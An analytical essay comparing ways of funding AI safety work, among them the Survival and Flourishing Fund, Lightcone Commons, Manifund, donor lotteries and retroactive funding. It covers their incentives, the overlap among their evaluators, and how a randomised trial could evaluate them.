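Dividing funding decisions among more evaluators does little to spread the financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies would lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and thought the true figure might be higher. A crash like that could reduce the money available to the Survival and Flourishing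 Fund and Lightcone Commons at the same time.

The judges overlap as well. Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two of them, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, as recommenders, and Mowshowitz served again in 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which another of the seven, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded. A donor who sees that both funding bodies supported a project should check whether the same person recommended it twice. Habryka hopes to recruit a wider group, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

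By November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its website that it had decided its first round of grants, and had published a report on them. Most of the funded work has barely begun, so any evidence so far is about how the platform chose projects rather than what they achieved. Its speed will be easier to judge than its results. Habryka expects decisions to take about two months on average, while applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund wait five months after the deadline. He hopes to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

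### Paying early and settling up later

Lightcone Commons lets a funder give "direct grantors" a budget they can spend without waiting for a round. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and evaluators later back the same project, the first $10,000 the evaluators allocate to it refills the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose past grants have turned out well.

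A grantor who makes ten grants of $10,000 will get $60,000 back if evaluators later support six of them, and $20,000 if they support two. This encourages the grantor to find good projects early, but also to guess what the evaluators will like. These aims differ most for the strange projects where a direct grantor could be most useful. Habryka suggests that funders partly refill the budgets of grantors whose projects narrowly fail to win the evaluators' support, which would reduce this problem.

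The rule also means that the first $10,000 of a recommended award gives the project no new money, because the project has already received that amount. An evaluator who forgets this will overestimate the effect of a small award. Refilling the budget can still be worthwhile because it lets the grantor take another risk.

In retroactive funding, someone pays for a project in advance, and a later funder pays them back, with a profit, if the project succeeds. The later funder can judge the finished work, which is much better evidence than a proposal. If a project costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success, the early backer must receive $500,000 for a success to break even on average. If only half of successful projects find a later funder, that price rises to $1 million.

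In existential-risk work, however, the buyer sees papers, tools or laws but still has to judge whether they made a catastrophe less likely, so an early backer is betting on the buyer's later judgement. The case for Manifund's early grants to Timaeus likewise depends on Coefficient's later opinion.

Paying only for success can also reward dangerous projects. Suppose a $100,000 project has a 20% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 20% chance of doing $3 million worth of harm, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected effect is a loss of $400,000, before counting the cost of the work. If a funder offers $600,000 for the good outcome, an early backer who puts in $100,000 still expects to get back $120,000. The funder can prevent this by refusing to reward projects that were reckless when they started, even if they turned out well. But the funder then has to judge risks that never materialised,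 and retroactive funding was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

### Regrantors, open rounds and lotteries

Manifund's regrantors resemble direct grantors, except that their budgets aren't refilled in later rounds. The FTX Future Fund tried the same idea on a much larger scale, but its money ran out before anyone could learn much about the quality of the grants. A donor who reads a public proposal on Manifund can see the applicant's own plan instead of an adviser's summary. The donor can also see how much other people have given, which can start a cascade of donors copying one another. Public criticism would help later donors, but people in a small field may prefer not to criticise a colleague under their own name.

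The platform grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round that funded 33 of 581 applications, or fewer than 6%. Choosing so small a share is difficult even for good reviewers. If one application in five was good and the reviewers judged 80% of applications correctly, they would have approved about 186, half of them good, and then had to choose 33 of those. Reviewers of scientific grants are particularly bad at ranking proposals that have passed a first test, so the 33 winners could easily have been little better than the next 33.

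Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so its evaluators could reconsider people whom others had turned down. Applicants can keep editing their proposals and do not have to start again for each funder, which saves them time. If earlier refusals stay hidden, evaluators also judge them afresh. By default, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*.

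Donor lotteries address a different problem. Careful research takes too much work to be worthwhile for anyone giving a small amount. Twenty donors might each put $5,000 into a pot, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all $100,000 goes. Each donor has a 5% chance of directing the whole pot, so on average they still direct $5,000.

Suppose 40 hours of research would make a donor's choice 20% better. That improvement is worth $1,000 on a $5,000 gift but $20,000 on the whole $100,000 pot. A donor who values an hour at $100 would put the research time at $4,000, and so would do the research for the pot but not for the small gift. The group then gets 40 hours of research. If each donor had given separately, it would have got almost none, or 800 hours of duplicated work if they had all done the research.

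The winner can look at projects directly, so a lottery can remove every intermediary. But the other 19 donors lose any influence over their money, and whatever they knew about good projects goes unused unless the winner asks. The winner may also pass the money to a professional grantmaker who they think would choose better. A lottery makes it more worthwhile to think hard about whom to trust, even if the winner then picks the fund that the donors would have used anyway.

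### What a fair comparison would need

These arrangements differ in who sees a project at first hand and who loses when a judgement is wrong.

| Arrangement | Who examines the project | Who bears a financial loss | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Speculators, then recommenders, often through summaries | The funders | Public grant lists; apparently no systematic follow-up |
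| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators, direct grantors and any donor with the time | The funders; grantors lose future budget | Too early |
| Manifund | Regrantors, or donors who read the proposals | Whoever supplied the money | A public record of regrants and some success stories |
| grantmaking.ai | The round's reviewers | The round's funders | The selection figures do not measure results |
| Donor lottery | The winner | All the entrants | Depends on what each winner reports |
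| Retroactive funding | The early backer, then the buyer | Mainly the early backer | The buyer's assessment of finished work |

Applicants bear losses that the table leaves out, such as the weeks they spend on unsuccessful proposals. A project can also harm people who had no part in the grant.

Nobody appears to have compared any of these arrangements with ordinary grantmaking by randomly assigning projects. Comparing their existing records would be misleading, because a regrantor who looks for unknown students and an investigator who renews large grants start with very different applicants.

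A randomised trial would need many projects. Suppose ordinary grantmakers and S-process recommenders each funded 100 projects from randomly divided pools, and each project had a 50% chance of meeting its goals in one group and a 65% chance in the other. A standard statistical test would detect this difference only slightly more than half the time. The test would usually miss a gap of five percentage points, which could still matter a great deal when funders spend a billion dollars a year.

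Funders could learn sooner how much the choice of procedure affects who gets money by sending the same applications to two groups that do not confer. Shared applications now make this fairly easy. To learn which procedure chooses better, funders could also fund a random selection of the projects that only one group wanted, then have an outsider assess them all two years later without knowing which group chose which project.
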